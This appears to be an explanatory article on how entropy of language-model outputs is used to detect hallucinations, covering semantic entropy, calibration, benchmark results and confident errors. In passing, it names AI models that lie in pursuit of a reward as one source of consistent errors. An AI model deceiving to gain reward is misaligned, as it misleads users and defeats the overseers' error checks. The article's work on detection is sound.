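# What the entropy of model outputs reveals about safety and what it hides

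## What is the entropy of a model's output?

The entropy of a language model's output measures how widely the model spreads probability over its possible outputs. It is zero when one particular output is certain, and it grows as more outputs become likely. Claude Shannon introduced the measure in 1948 as part of information theory. Safety researchers use it to detect made-up answers, decide when a system should decline to answer, monitor training runs and flag harmful requests. These uses assume that uncertainty accompanies problems, which is only partly true, since a model can be uncertain about a correct answer or confident in a wrong one.

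### From tokens to a number

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one, often three or four characters long. At each step the model takes the text so far and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities that add up to one. The system draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

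An outcome of probability p carries a surprise of −ln p. A certain outcome carries none, and an outcome with probability 0.05 carries 3.00. Entropy is the average surprise, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. Logarithms to base 2 give bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose only three tokens can come next, with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The likely token contributes 0.9 × 0.105 = 0.095 nats and each unlikely one contributes 0.05 × 3.00 = 0.150, for a total of 0.39 nats. Entropy is highest when all the options are equally likely, and for n options that maximum is ln n. It is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, for three tokens and about 11.5 nats for a single step with a vocabulary of 100,000.

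### Tokens, sequences and meanings

The entropy formula gives different values depending on what counts as an outcome. Token entropy is the entropy of the next-token distribution at one step, and researchers usually average it over a response. Sequence entropy is the entropy of the distribution over complete responses. There are too many possible responses to list, so researchers estimate it by sampling some and averaging their surprise. Sequence entropy equals the sum of the expected token entropies at each step, so it tends to grow with length, and many methods divide by length to compensate. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) also do this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, while acknowledging that the practice has little theoretical justification.

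Their measure, semantic entropy, treats meanings as the outcomes by grouping sampled answers that mean the same thing and computing the entropy over the groups. In one of their examples, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not. These answers differ by only one letter, but semantic entropy puts them in separate groups because they mean different things.

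In an invented example, two models answer this question. Model A always answers G12C but words it in four equally likely ways. Model B always uses the same fluent sentence except for the last letter, which is C half the time and D the other half. Every response is twenty tokens long.

| Entropy in nats | Model A (one answer, four wordings) | Model B (one wording, two answers) |
| --- | --- | --- |
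| Token entropy, averaged over the response | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Sequence entropy | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0 | 0.69 |

Model A seems less certain than the other model when measured by token or sequence entropy. Only the entropy over meanings identifies the other model as the one whose answer depends on the random seed. Averaging makes token entropy even less informative, because the average includes nineteen predictable tokens and only one that matters.

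### Temperature and access

Temperature, T, is a setting that changes the next-token distribution before the system samples from it, without changing the ranking of the tokens. The system divides every logit by T, which is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 2, the probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 become 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16, and the entropy rises from 0.39 to 0.85 nats. At T = 0.5, the entropy falls to 0.04 nats. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top token, and as T grows, the distribution approaches a uniform one.

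Raising the temperature raises the entropy of a single distribution, and *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) gives a short proof. The paper also shows that the entropy of whole responses can fall instead. For example, suppose the first token opens a list with probability 0.9, after which a hundred continuations are equally likely, and ends the response with probability 0.1. The sequence entropy is 4.47 nats at T = 1 but 4.02 at T = 2, because at the higher temperature more responses end at the first token and fewer reach the hundred continuations. Semantic entropy also falls in this example if the continuations differ in meaning, though it usually rises with temperature. As T approaches zero, semantic entropy normally vanishes however uncertain the model is, because every sample is the same, so Farquhar and colleagues draw their samples at temperature 1.

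The measures also differ in the access they need. Token entropy requires the model's probabilities at each step, and the usual estimate of sequence entropy requires the probability of each sampled response. A discrete variant of semantic entropy needs only repeated samples, because it uses the share of answers in each group as that group's probability. Farquhar and colleagues used this variant on GPT-4, which did not expose its probabilities at the time. In their tests on other models, the variant performed about as well as the full version.

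*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) reports that the OpenAI API and vLLM, a common program for running models, typically return log-probabilities for a temperature of T = 1, regardless of the temperature used to sample the tokens. If someone samples at T = 0.2 and computes token entropy from these log-probabilities, they get the entropy of the T = 1 distribution rather than the one that produced the text.

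### Why correctness needs an outside reference

No correct answer has entered the calculation so far. Bringing one in takes a second distribution. Write p for the true distribution over answers and q for the model's. The cross-entropy H(p,q) is the average of −ln q(x) when the outcomes come from p, in other words the model's average surprise at what turns out to be true. In machine learning the same quantity goes by the name of log loss. It splits into two parts:

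H(p,q) = H(p) + KL(p||q)

The first part is the entropy of the true distribution p, which is the lowest loss any model can reach. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(p(x)/q(x)) under p, where q is the model's distribution. It is zero only when the two distributions agree. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the part of the loss that a model could still avoid.

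Suppose the model with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 is now choosing among three answers. If the answer it favours is right, the KL divergence is 0.11 nats. If one of the others is right, the divergence is 3.00 nats. If the true distribution is also 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the divergence is zero. The model's entropy is 0.39 nats in all three cases, because it depends only on the model's distribution q, and the cases differ only in the true distribution p.

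More elaborate statistics of q do not get around this, because nothing computed from q alone can show how far q is from the true distribution. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any q over K answers, the KL divergence between the true distribution and q could be zero or could be at least ln K. It is zero if the true distribution equals q. It is at least ln K if the true distribution puts all its probability on the answer that q rates least likely, since q gives that answer a probability of at most 1/K.

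Entropy is nonetheless useful when each question has exactly one right answer. High entropy then means that no answer, including the right one, has much probability, so the divergence must be large. Low entropy guarantees less, because most of the probability is on one answer and that answer may be wrong. Tomov and colleagues can only bound how often this happens, and the bound depends on the model's average loss being small, which means the model must already be mostly right.

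### Missing knowledge and open questions

Many questions have no single right answer. Statisticians call uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic, and uncertainty inherent in the question or the world aleatoric. "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?" has one answer, insulin, so a model that spreads its probability over several hormones lacks knowledge. But spreading probability over several medications may be appropriate when the question is "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?", because more than one answer is acceptable.

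Both examples come from Tomov and colleagues, who also estimated true answer distributions by counting how often facts occur together in text. For a question asking for one essential component of the fire triangle, they estimated probabilities of 0.36 for fuel, 0.35 for heat and 0.29 for oxygen, which gives an entropy of 1.1 nats. A model that has learned this distribution perfectly has about the same entropy as a model that guesses blindly among three candidates for a question with a single answer. On their datasets of questions with several correct answers, the standard uncertainty measures did little better than chance at detecting missing knowledge.

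A question can also be open because its wording is ambiguous. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, give the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", where "dyslexia" and "anagram" are both valid answers. They found that semantic entropy tracked errors strongly on unambiguous questions and only weakly on ambiguous ones. They cite estimates that over half of natural search queries are ambiguous, as are about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark that people generally treat as unambiguous.

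*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman et al., 2026) points out that the two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. A system asked "Who won the championship in 2024?" should ask which championship the user means, but if the question is clear and concerns an obscure fact, it should hedge or look the fact up. The system cannot distinguish these cases from a single entropy score.

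### Calibration and AUROC

Researchers judge an uncertainty measure mainly by its calibration and its AUROC. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. AUROC measures only ranking. It is the chance that a detector scores a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

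A measure can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If 70% of a model's answers are right and it reports 70% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and its confidence doesn't help find the errors. Dai and colleagues make the same point about a forecaster that always reports the base rate. Conversely, halving every confidence score ruins the calibration but leaves the AUROC unchanged.

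A model's calibration depends a good deal on its training. Pretraining produces a base model by fitting it to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues with the same loss on examples of good responses. Preference training moves the model towards answers that people prefer or a reward model scores highly, either through reinforcement learning (RLHF) or by training directly on pairs of better and worse answers (DPO). Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards the model when its answer passes an automatic check, such as a set of tests for code.

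Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both minimise cross-entropy, so there is reason to expect them to produce calibrated models. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60%, shifting probability away from its most likely answers would lower its loss, and training should already have made such a simple correction. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* and extend it from tokens to meanings. They sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 evaluations, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. The argument does not cover preference training or RLVR, and many models trained in those ways were overconfident.

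Step-by-step reasoning also disrupted calibration. Base models that reasoned through school maths problems before answering were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a weak plurality of their answers, so they had high accuracy despite fairly high entropy over answers.

### Does a model's entropy match its loss?

Long texts usually have no single answer to check, so *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) uses a different test, which earlier work had proposed. A model is entropy calibrated if its entropy over its own generations equals its log loss on human text, meaning that its own text is, on average, as hard for it to predict as human text. This is weaker than ordinary calibration because it averages over all prompts, so overconfidence on some prompts can cancel underconfidence on others.

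They had models of 0.4 to 72 billion parameters from four families (Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia) continue Wikipedia passages, short stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. The base models had too much entropy. Their log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, while the entropy of their own text kept rising. The usual explanation is that errors accumulate, because a model that generates an odd token has to continue from it and drifts further from its training data.

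On the two prose datasets, the gap shrank with model size to the power of about −0.05, so a model ten times larger has a gap only about 11% smaller. The newer model families did somewhat better, with exponents around −0.13. For code the exponent was about −0.3, which halves the gap for each tenfold increase in size. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference between prose and code to rare tokens. Prose has a longer tail of them, and more training data keeps adding new ones that the model has seen only once. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the study included only one code dataset.

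In the printed samples from Qwen2.5-14B, passages with an average entropy above about 5 nats are gibberish, those near 2.5 read like ordinary encyclopedia prose, and those below 1 are repetitive or copy the training data. Fluent passages may not make sense, whatever their entropy. For example, one passage at 0.82 nats dates the outbreak of the Second World War to 1941, then says that "following" it a Japanese battleship took part in an incident of late 1940.

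Developers can reduce entropy by lowering the temperature, but this raised the log loss on human text, which means that the model covered less of what people write. Instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant, mostly did the same, and it left the largest models with too little entropy instead of too much. (Llama 3 was an exception, possibly because of a tokenizer fault.) Cao and colleagues prove that a procedure could in principle calibrate entropy without raising the loss, by adjusting each candidate token's probability according to how much entropy would follow it. But the procedure would need a separate predictor for every candidate token at every step, so nobody can run it in practice.

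## How does semantic entropy detect hallucinations, and how well?

People now use "hallucination" for almost any false statement by a language model. Semantic entropy targets a narrower class that Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. These are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the model gives a different one when asked again with a new random seed. A model tends to vary its answers when it is making them up and to repeat an answer it has learned. The method cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time, such as a popular misconception.

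Kuhn and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues revised it for their 2024 paper in *Nature*.

### From ten answers to one number

The method starts by sampling several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten at temperature 1. They drew one more at temperature 0.1, treated it as the model's best answer and marked only that one as right or wrong.

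The next step groups the ten answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" pass this test. The test must include the question, because the word "Paris" entails nothing by itself. A language model judges whether one answer entails another. Farquhar and colleagues mostly used GPT-3.5, which received the question and two answers and replied with "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". A small model trained only to recognise entailment is an alternative that uses less compute. To save comparisons, the algorithm checks each new answer against just one member of each existing group, and starts a new group if nothing matches.

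Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of Australia ten times, in ten different wordings. Seven answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The discrete version of semantic entropy uses these counts as probabilities:

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

The score would be zero if all ten answers agreed and ln 10, or 2.30 nats, if they all differed.

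The full version also uses the probability p(s) that the model gave to each sampled answer s. It adds these up within each group C, rescales the totals so that they sum to one, and takes the entropy:

P(C) = Σ p(s) over the answers in C, divided by Σ p(s) over all the answers

SE ≈ −Σ P(C) ln P(C)

If each Canberra answer has a probability of 0.8, each Sydney answer 0.5 and the Melbourne answer 0.4, the group totals are 5.6, 1.0 and 0.4. Rescaling them to sum to one gives probabilities of 0.80, 0.14 and 0.06, and the entropy falls to 0.62 nats. The estimator needs this step because Farquhar and colleagues normalise for length, using the geometric mean of the token probabilities as p(s) instead of their product, so the totals can add up to more than one.

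The 2023 version took a plain average of log-probabilities over the samples. In a blog post about the *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues report that weighting by probability worked much better. But the weighting can give the wrong entropy if the same sentence is sampled more than once. If a model has only two possible sentences, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and ten samples split eight to two, adding a sentence's probability every time it appears gives totals of 6.4 and 0.4. The resulting entropy is 0.22 nats, but the true value is 0.50. The more probable sentence gets too much weight because its probability is counted both in how often it appears and in the amount added each time. The sum should run over distinct sentences instead. The discrete version doesn't have this problem.

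Using few samples also makes the measurement coarse. With ten samples, the smallest discrete score above zero is 0.33 nats, which occurs when nine answers agree and one differs. With five, it is 0.50. If the model gives an alternative answer a 10% chance, ten samples will miss it about 35% of the time and five will miss it about 59% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues nonetheless advise that about five samples are plenty.

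### What the 2024 study found

The *Nature* study used 400 test questions from each of five datasets: trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), life sciences (BioASQ), real Google searches (NQ-Open) and school maths word problems (SVAMP). Some of these datasets come with passages that contain the answers, but Farquhar and colleagues withheld them because the models made too few errors to study when given the passages. Six models answered each question in one sentence: LLaMA 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion.

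Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and dataset. Plain entropy, computed over the length-normalised sequences without grouping, reached 0.691. P(True) reached 0.698. This method shows the model its own sampled answers and a candidate answer, asks whether the candidate is true, and uses the probability of "true" as the confidence. A logistic regression trained on the model's final hidden state (the internal vector from which it computes the next token) reached 0.687. Semantic entropy averaged between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size, while P(True) improved as the models grew, so the gap between them might shrink with more capable models.

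These scores count every kind of error, including the consistent ones that semantic entropy cannot detect, so Farquhar and colleagues regard them as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations. The trained classifier could in principle learn to spot any kind of error, yet it did worse than semantic entropy, so they suggest that confabulations make up a large part of models' errors. That inference depends on the classifier being good, but it was a simple model trained on at most 400 questions per dataset. In newer tests, described below, stronger classifiers that use hidden states beat semantic entropy by a wide margin.

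### Splitting long texts into claims

Comparing whole paragraphs doesn't work because each contains many claims, and two versions may agree on some and differ on others. Resampling one sentence at a time doesn't work either, because the entropy then reflects uncertainty about what to mention next. In a biography, for instance, the next sentence may be about the person's family in one sample and their profession in another.

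Farquhar and colleagues handle this by turning claims into questions. A language model splits the text into separate factual claims and writes questions that each claim would answer. From "She was born in Leeds" it might produce "Where was she born?" The original model then answers each question three times. The algorithm groups these answers and the original claim by meaning, computes the discrete entropy, and averages it over the questions for that claim. A question's entropy is zero if all three answers match the claim, and 1.39 nats if the answers and the claim all differ from one another.

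The researchers tested semantic entropy on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other biographical material online. They checked the 150 claims in these biographies by hand. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than both asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true and using a version of P(True) adapted to paragraphs. When the researchers discarded the claims each method rated most suspect, the remaining claims were more accurate with semantic entropy until about 20% were gone, after which P(True) did slightly better. The sample is too small to rank methods that perform about equally well.

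### Cheaper substitutes

Farquhar and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computation as answering the question once, because it requires extra samples and comparisons between them. Researchers have since tried to get the same information from a single answer.

Kossen and colleagues, in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), trained small classifiers to predict from a model's hidden states whether its semantic entropy would be high or low. Making the training data still requires sampling and grouping answers, but after that each new question needs only one pass through the model. The probes also worked on the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had generated anything. They did worse than probes trained on whether answers were correct when tested on the kind of questions used in training, but better on unseen tasks. They need access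 to hidden states, so users of most commercial models can't use them.

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) propose the Calibrated Entropy Score in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*. The method needs only token probabilities, from which it calculates the token entropies of a single response. It compares these with token entropies from a reference set of earlier responses, preferably correct ones. It finds the share of reference entropies at or below the new response's mean token entropy and the share at or below its maximum, then takes the square root of the product of the two shares. If the mean exceeds 60% of the reference entropies and the maximum exceeds 99%, the score is √(0.60 × 0.99) = 0.77. The score includes the maximum because averaging can hide a single highly uncertain token, such as a date or a name.

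They tested ten models on eight question sets, with 500 responses for each pair. A variant that builds its reference from all responses, without any labels, had an average rank of 6.29 among 17 methods, where the best was 6.16. It beat semantic entropy in 72% of the head-to-head comparisons, but the overall difference between the two was not statistically significant. The paper presents two of the models as representative, and averaging their results over the eight question sets gives these AUROCs:

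| Method | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calibrated Entropy Score, no labels | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Length-normalised entropy, one response | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy, full version | 0.64 | 0.58 |

Most of the advantage over semantic entropy thus comes from using token entropy, and the new formula adds only about 0.005. Discrete semantic entropy also beat the full version in 15 of the 16 comparisons behind the table, although Farquhar and colleagues had found the two about equal. Villani and colleagues built the reference and measured the AUROC on the same 500 responses, which may inflate their score slightly. They also tested only short answers, and warn that the method loses power on responses of fewer than ten tokens.

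### Results on newer models

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive comparison so far, and it proposes no detector of its own. It tests 16 detection methods, one of them in two versions, on 17 datasets that include trivia, multiple-choice questions, summaries, maths, code and tool use. GPT-4o mini judged which responses were correct. The table gives the AUROC averaged over all the datasets. Perplexity, the simplest baseline, is the exponential of the average surprise of the tokens in a single response.

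| Model | Semantic entropy | Perplexity | Best detector | Rank of semantic entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.588 | 0.648 | 0.757 | 15th of 17 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.584 | 0.686 | 0.757 | 16th |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.603 | 0.732 | 0.784 | 16th |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.621 | 0.664 | 0.755 | 13th |

In every case, the best detector was a classifier that Li and colleagues trained on hidden states, using correct and incorrect responses from the same datasets. This training gave it an advantage over semantic entropy that may not carry over to new kinds of questions. Perplexity needs no training or extra samples, yet it also beat semantic entropy on all four models.

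Part of the fall from 0.79 comes from the wider range of tasks. On TriviaQA alone, semantic entropy scored between 0.70 and 0.79 on these four models and Llama 3.3 70B, but perplexity again scored higher, between 0.76 and 0.91. On the SVAMP maths problems, which were also in the *Nature* study, semantic entropy scored between 0.50 and 0.69.

The implementation may explain some of the rest. Li and colleagues drew five samples instead of ten, and grouped them with a small entailment model instead of GPT-3.5. They also weighted each sample by its sequence probability, and their description of this step mentions no length normalisation. Without it, two samples of a hundred tokens that differ by 5 nats in log-probability, a small difference at that length, get weights of 0.993 and 0.007, so the entropy is close to zero even if the two answers mean different things. The newer models may also contribute,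 because preference training can reduce the variety of a model's answers.

Li and colleagues also measured running time, using Llama 3.2 3B on four of the datasets. Semantic entropy took 444 seconds per hundred questions, compared with 4.5 for perplexity. Grouping took less than a tenth of a second per question, so nearly all of the time went on generating the extra samples. The benchmark also lists semantic entropy probes, with averages from 0.62 to 0.78. But according to the paper's implementation notes, Li and colleagues trained these probes on labels marking answers as correct or incorrect. That makes them ordinary accuracy probes, so their scores are little evidence of how well Kossen and colleagues' method works.

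*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), a much smaller benchmark, tested six detectors on 600 responses from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Semantic entropy came fourth with an AUROC of 0.527, and only after Cherif had reversed its score. Without the reversal, the AUROC was 0.473, because correct answers varied slightly more in meaning than wrong ones. Someone using the detector on new questions would not know to reverse the score.

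The evidence for the reversal is weak. Cherif pooled three datasets with very different error rates. The models got 93% of answers wrong on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, but only 2.5% wrong on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. On TruthfulQA, the original score tended to be higher for wrong answers, as it should be, with an AUROC of about 0.55. On ARC-Challenge the AUROC was 0.30, but the models made only five errors there in 200 answers. Pooling adds to the problem, because any difference in entropy between the datasets looks like a difference between right and wrong answers. The safest conclusion is that semantic entropy was close to useless on these small models.

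Other recent tests found AUROCs in the same range. In *Inv-Entropy*, Song, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested semantic entropy on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and its AUROC ranged from 0.518 on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, to 0.679 on SciQ, a set of science questions, with 0.579 on TriviaQA. *BEACON* (2026) reports 0.595 for semantic entropy alone and 0.825 for the best run of a detector that combines it with 30 other features, such as whether the answer stays the same when the question is paraphrased. Both papers propose rival methods, and authors have little reason to tune a baseline carefully. The same caution applies to the baselines in the *Nature* paper. Li and colleagues had no rival method to promote, and their averages are no higher.

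For models released since 2024, it is more realistic to expect an AUROC of about 0.6 than 0.79. Semantic entropy is still useful for short factual questions, especially when an interface returns only text and perplexity can't be computed. When token probabilities are available, perplexity is the first thing to try.

### When high entropy is a false alarm

Semantic entropy can also wrongly flag acceptable answers, either because the grouping is too strict or because the question has more than one good answer.

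Farquhar and colleagues give an example of strict grouping. LLaMA 2 Chat 70B correctly answered that BSkyB's digital service was launched on 1 October 1998, but some of its samples gave the full date and others only the year. The date entails the year but not the reverse, so the algorithm put them in separate groups and flagged the answer as a confabulation. Two of the three printed samples give the date and one gives the year, a split that by itself would give an entropy of 0.64 nats. Plain entropy got this case right because the sentences were nearly identical.

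Looser grouping causes the opposite error. For a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames, the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer. They are close enough in many contexts, but only "brain" is right here, so grouping them together hides an important disagreement. No fixed rule can suit every question, because the level of detail needed depends on what the person wants to know. Farquhar and colleagues recommend checking real examples before relying on the method.

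Strict grouping is more of a problem for longer answers, because each added detail is another point on which two samples can differ, and a single difference is enough to separate them. If all five samples fall into separate groups, the discrete score is 1.61 nats whether the answer is right or wrong. This may partly explain why semantic entropy scored only 0.52 to 0.56 on summaries in Li and colleagues' benchmark, although most other detectors also did badly there. It also fits Cherif's explanation that the score reversed because the small models framed their correct answers in varied ways but converged on the same misconceptions when they were wrong.

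Better grouping would not help with ambiguous questions or questions that have several right answers, because the samples do differ in meaning. Tomov et al. and Staliūnaitė et al. found that uncertainty measures do poorly on such questions. False alarms on these questions are also hard to notice in an evaluation. If the dataset lists only one of two valid answers, a model that gives the other is marked wrong, and the warning is scored as correct.

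Some researchers treat high entropy as a sign of ambiguity rather than hallucination. *CLAIM* (2026) describes a system that collects answers from several models, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups, as a hallucination detector would. The system then uses the entropy to decide whether to ask the user a clarifying question.

Telling ambiguity apart from missing knowledge requires more information than the spread of the answers. In 2024, Yadkori and colleagues proposed a measure that gets this information by asking the question again with the model's earlier answer in the prompt. It measures how strongly the second answer depends on the first, as the KL divergence between the distribution of observed answer pairs and the distribution expected if the two answers were independent. Staliūnaitė and colleagues include it among the measures in their error predictors.

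Suppose two models each split their first answers evenly between A and B, so that both have a semantic entropy of 0.69 nats. The first model has learned that A and B are both correct, and seeing one doesn't change how often it gives the other, so its divergence is zero. The second model is guessing and repeats whatever answer it sees in the prompt, which gives a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Real models will fit these cases less neatly, because a model may repeat an answer from its prompt even when it has learned several correct ones, or treat that answer as a sign that the user wants a different one.

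## How can a model be wrong with low entropy?

A model can be wrong with low entropy when it gives the same wrong answer every time. If it names Sydney as the capital of Australia in all ten samples, its semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be if it named Canberra in all ten.

Perplexity can't detect consistent errors either, and drawing more samples doesn't help because they come from the same distribution. A detector needs information from another source, such as a different question, a second model, labelled examples or a reference book. We can't tell from this argument how often models make consistent errors, and entropy would still be a good detector if they were rare.

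Farquhar and colleagues exclude consistent errors from their definition of confabulation, whether the errors come from falsehoods in the training data, lies in pursuit of a reward or reasoning that fails the same way every time. They expect these errors to need separate remedies, because the causes differ even when the symptoms look alike. The University of Oxford's press release for the study, *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, quotes Farquhar as saying that the most dangerous AI failures are "confident and systematic".

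Low entropy can also mean that the model has declined to answer. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that models trained to say "I don't know" do so with low entropy, so entropy cannot distinguish an honest refusal from a confident factual answer.

### Errors on facts that the model knows

The simplest explanation for a confident error is that the model never learned the right answer. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors that models make even when they know the answer. They asked Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each question six times, using questions from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. The model produced one answer by picking the most probable token at every step, and the other five were sampled at temperature 0.5. The researchers counted a model as knowing the answer if all six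 matched the dataset's answer.

By this test, about 66% of the TriviaQA questions and between 31% and 35% of those in Natural Questions counted as known. The models got nearly all the remaining questions wrong all six times. Fewer than 6% of questions fell in between.

The researchers then asked the known questions again with different prompts. Some prompts urged the model to be accurate, some were written in the voice of a particular persona, and some resembled ordinary requests for help. Another described two students taking a hard test and contained deliberate typos. The models now gave wrong answers to 4% to 6% of the TriviaQA questions they knew, and 7% to 14% of those in Natural Questions. Llama, for instance, had answered that Greenland's national animal is the polar bear, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses.

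To check that their test identified knowledge, Simhi and colleagues tried to correct the errors by steering, which adds a vector to the model's hidden states as it runs. The vector pointed from the average state for wrong answers towards the average state for right ones. Steering can only bring out information the model already contains. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, compared with 5% to 7% on questions the model had failed six times. The difference supports the classification, although most errors in both groups remained.

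They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones in a sample with equal numbers of each. They used equal numbers to be cautious, because the natural proportions would have lowered the threshold and counted more errors as certain. Even so, between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions were highly certain, depending on the model, dataset and measure. The table gives the shares for Mistral 7B before and after instruction tuning.

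| Measure of certainty | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, tuned | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-token probability | 17.6% | 22.4% | 39.6% | 28.7% |
| Gap between top two tokens | 18.1% | 21.8% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 11.2% | 22.8% | 20.0% | 31.2% |

Semantic entropy missed the fewest high-certainty errors for the base model, but it lost this advantage after tuning. The paper's printed formula for semantic entropy averages −ln p over the groups without weighting them by probability, so a split of 0.9 to 0.1 scores 1.20 nats instead of the usual 0.33. The standard formula might therefore give somewhat different shares.

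*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found shares between 10% and 40% using just two prompts.

These percentages apply to a small group of errors. Mistral's base model knew 65% of the TriviaQA answers, got about 5% of those wrong under the realistic prompts, and was certain, as measured by semantic entropy, in about 11% of those errors. Multiplying the three gives about 0.4% of all questions, and the same calculation for Natural Questions gives about 0.6%. But the study deliberately leaves out confident errors, such as common misconceptions, on questions that the model can't answer. The models got far more questions wrong because they lacked the knowledge than because the prompt changed. The total share of errors with low entropy, which the study doesn't measure, could therefore be much larger than 0.6% of questions.

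### Errors that build on earlier errors

In a long response, a model may be uncertain when it makes its first error and confident in the errors that follow from it. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied this by comparing each model with a stronger reference model, token by token. Write p for the model's distribution over the next token and r for the reference model's. The disagreement about a token x is

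d(x) = ln p(x) − ln r(x)

If the average is taken over tokens drawn from p, the mean disagreement is the KL divergence of p from r. The mean squared disagreement then splits into two parts:

E[d²] = KL(p||r)² + Var[d]

Chakrabarti calls the first part squared bias and the second part risk. Bias is large when the model assigns its own likely tokens much higher probability than the reference model does. Risk, which is a variance, is large when the two models' probabilities differ much more for some candidate tokens than for others.

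For example, suppose the model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and the reference model gives them 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001. Both models give the first token the same probability, so the bias is small. But the third token is fifty times more likely under the model than under the reference. The mean squared disagreement is 0.79, made up of 0.03 from squared bias and 0.76 from variance. The model's entropy is 0.39 nats regardless of the reference model's distribution.

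Entropy does appear in the formula, because the KL divergence equals the cross-entropy between the two models minus the entropy of p. Chakrabarti concludes that entropy affects only the bias and that the model's own distribution reveals nothing about the variance. The second claim goes too far, because expanding the variance gives

Var[d] = Var[ln p] + Var[ln r] − 2 Cov[ln p, ln r]

and the first term depends only on the model. What does hold is that neither the bias nor the variance can be worked out without the reference model.

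To see how these quantities change around an error, Chakrabarti had Qwen3 models write long answers to 401 open-ended factual prompts. A Claude model with web search split the answers into claims and marked each one as supported or unsupported. The table shows how the quantities changed at the first unsupported claim in answers from Qwen3-8B, with Qwen3-14B as the reference model.

| Quantity in nats | Just before | At the first unsupported claim | Level it settles to | Tokens for the spike to halve |
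| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.2 |
| Bias | 0.29 | 1.19 | 0.38 | 2.8 |
| Standard deviation of the disagreement | 0.75 | 1.51 | 0.82 | 4.4 |

Entropy spikes when the model has to choose a name, date or other detail without much evidence for any option. Its choice then becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next token. For example, a model writing a biography may be unsure where someone was born and wrongly choose Leeds, but it can then add with little uncertainty that the person grew up in Yorkshire. Entropy measures uncertainty given the text so far, which now includes the mistake.

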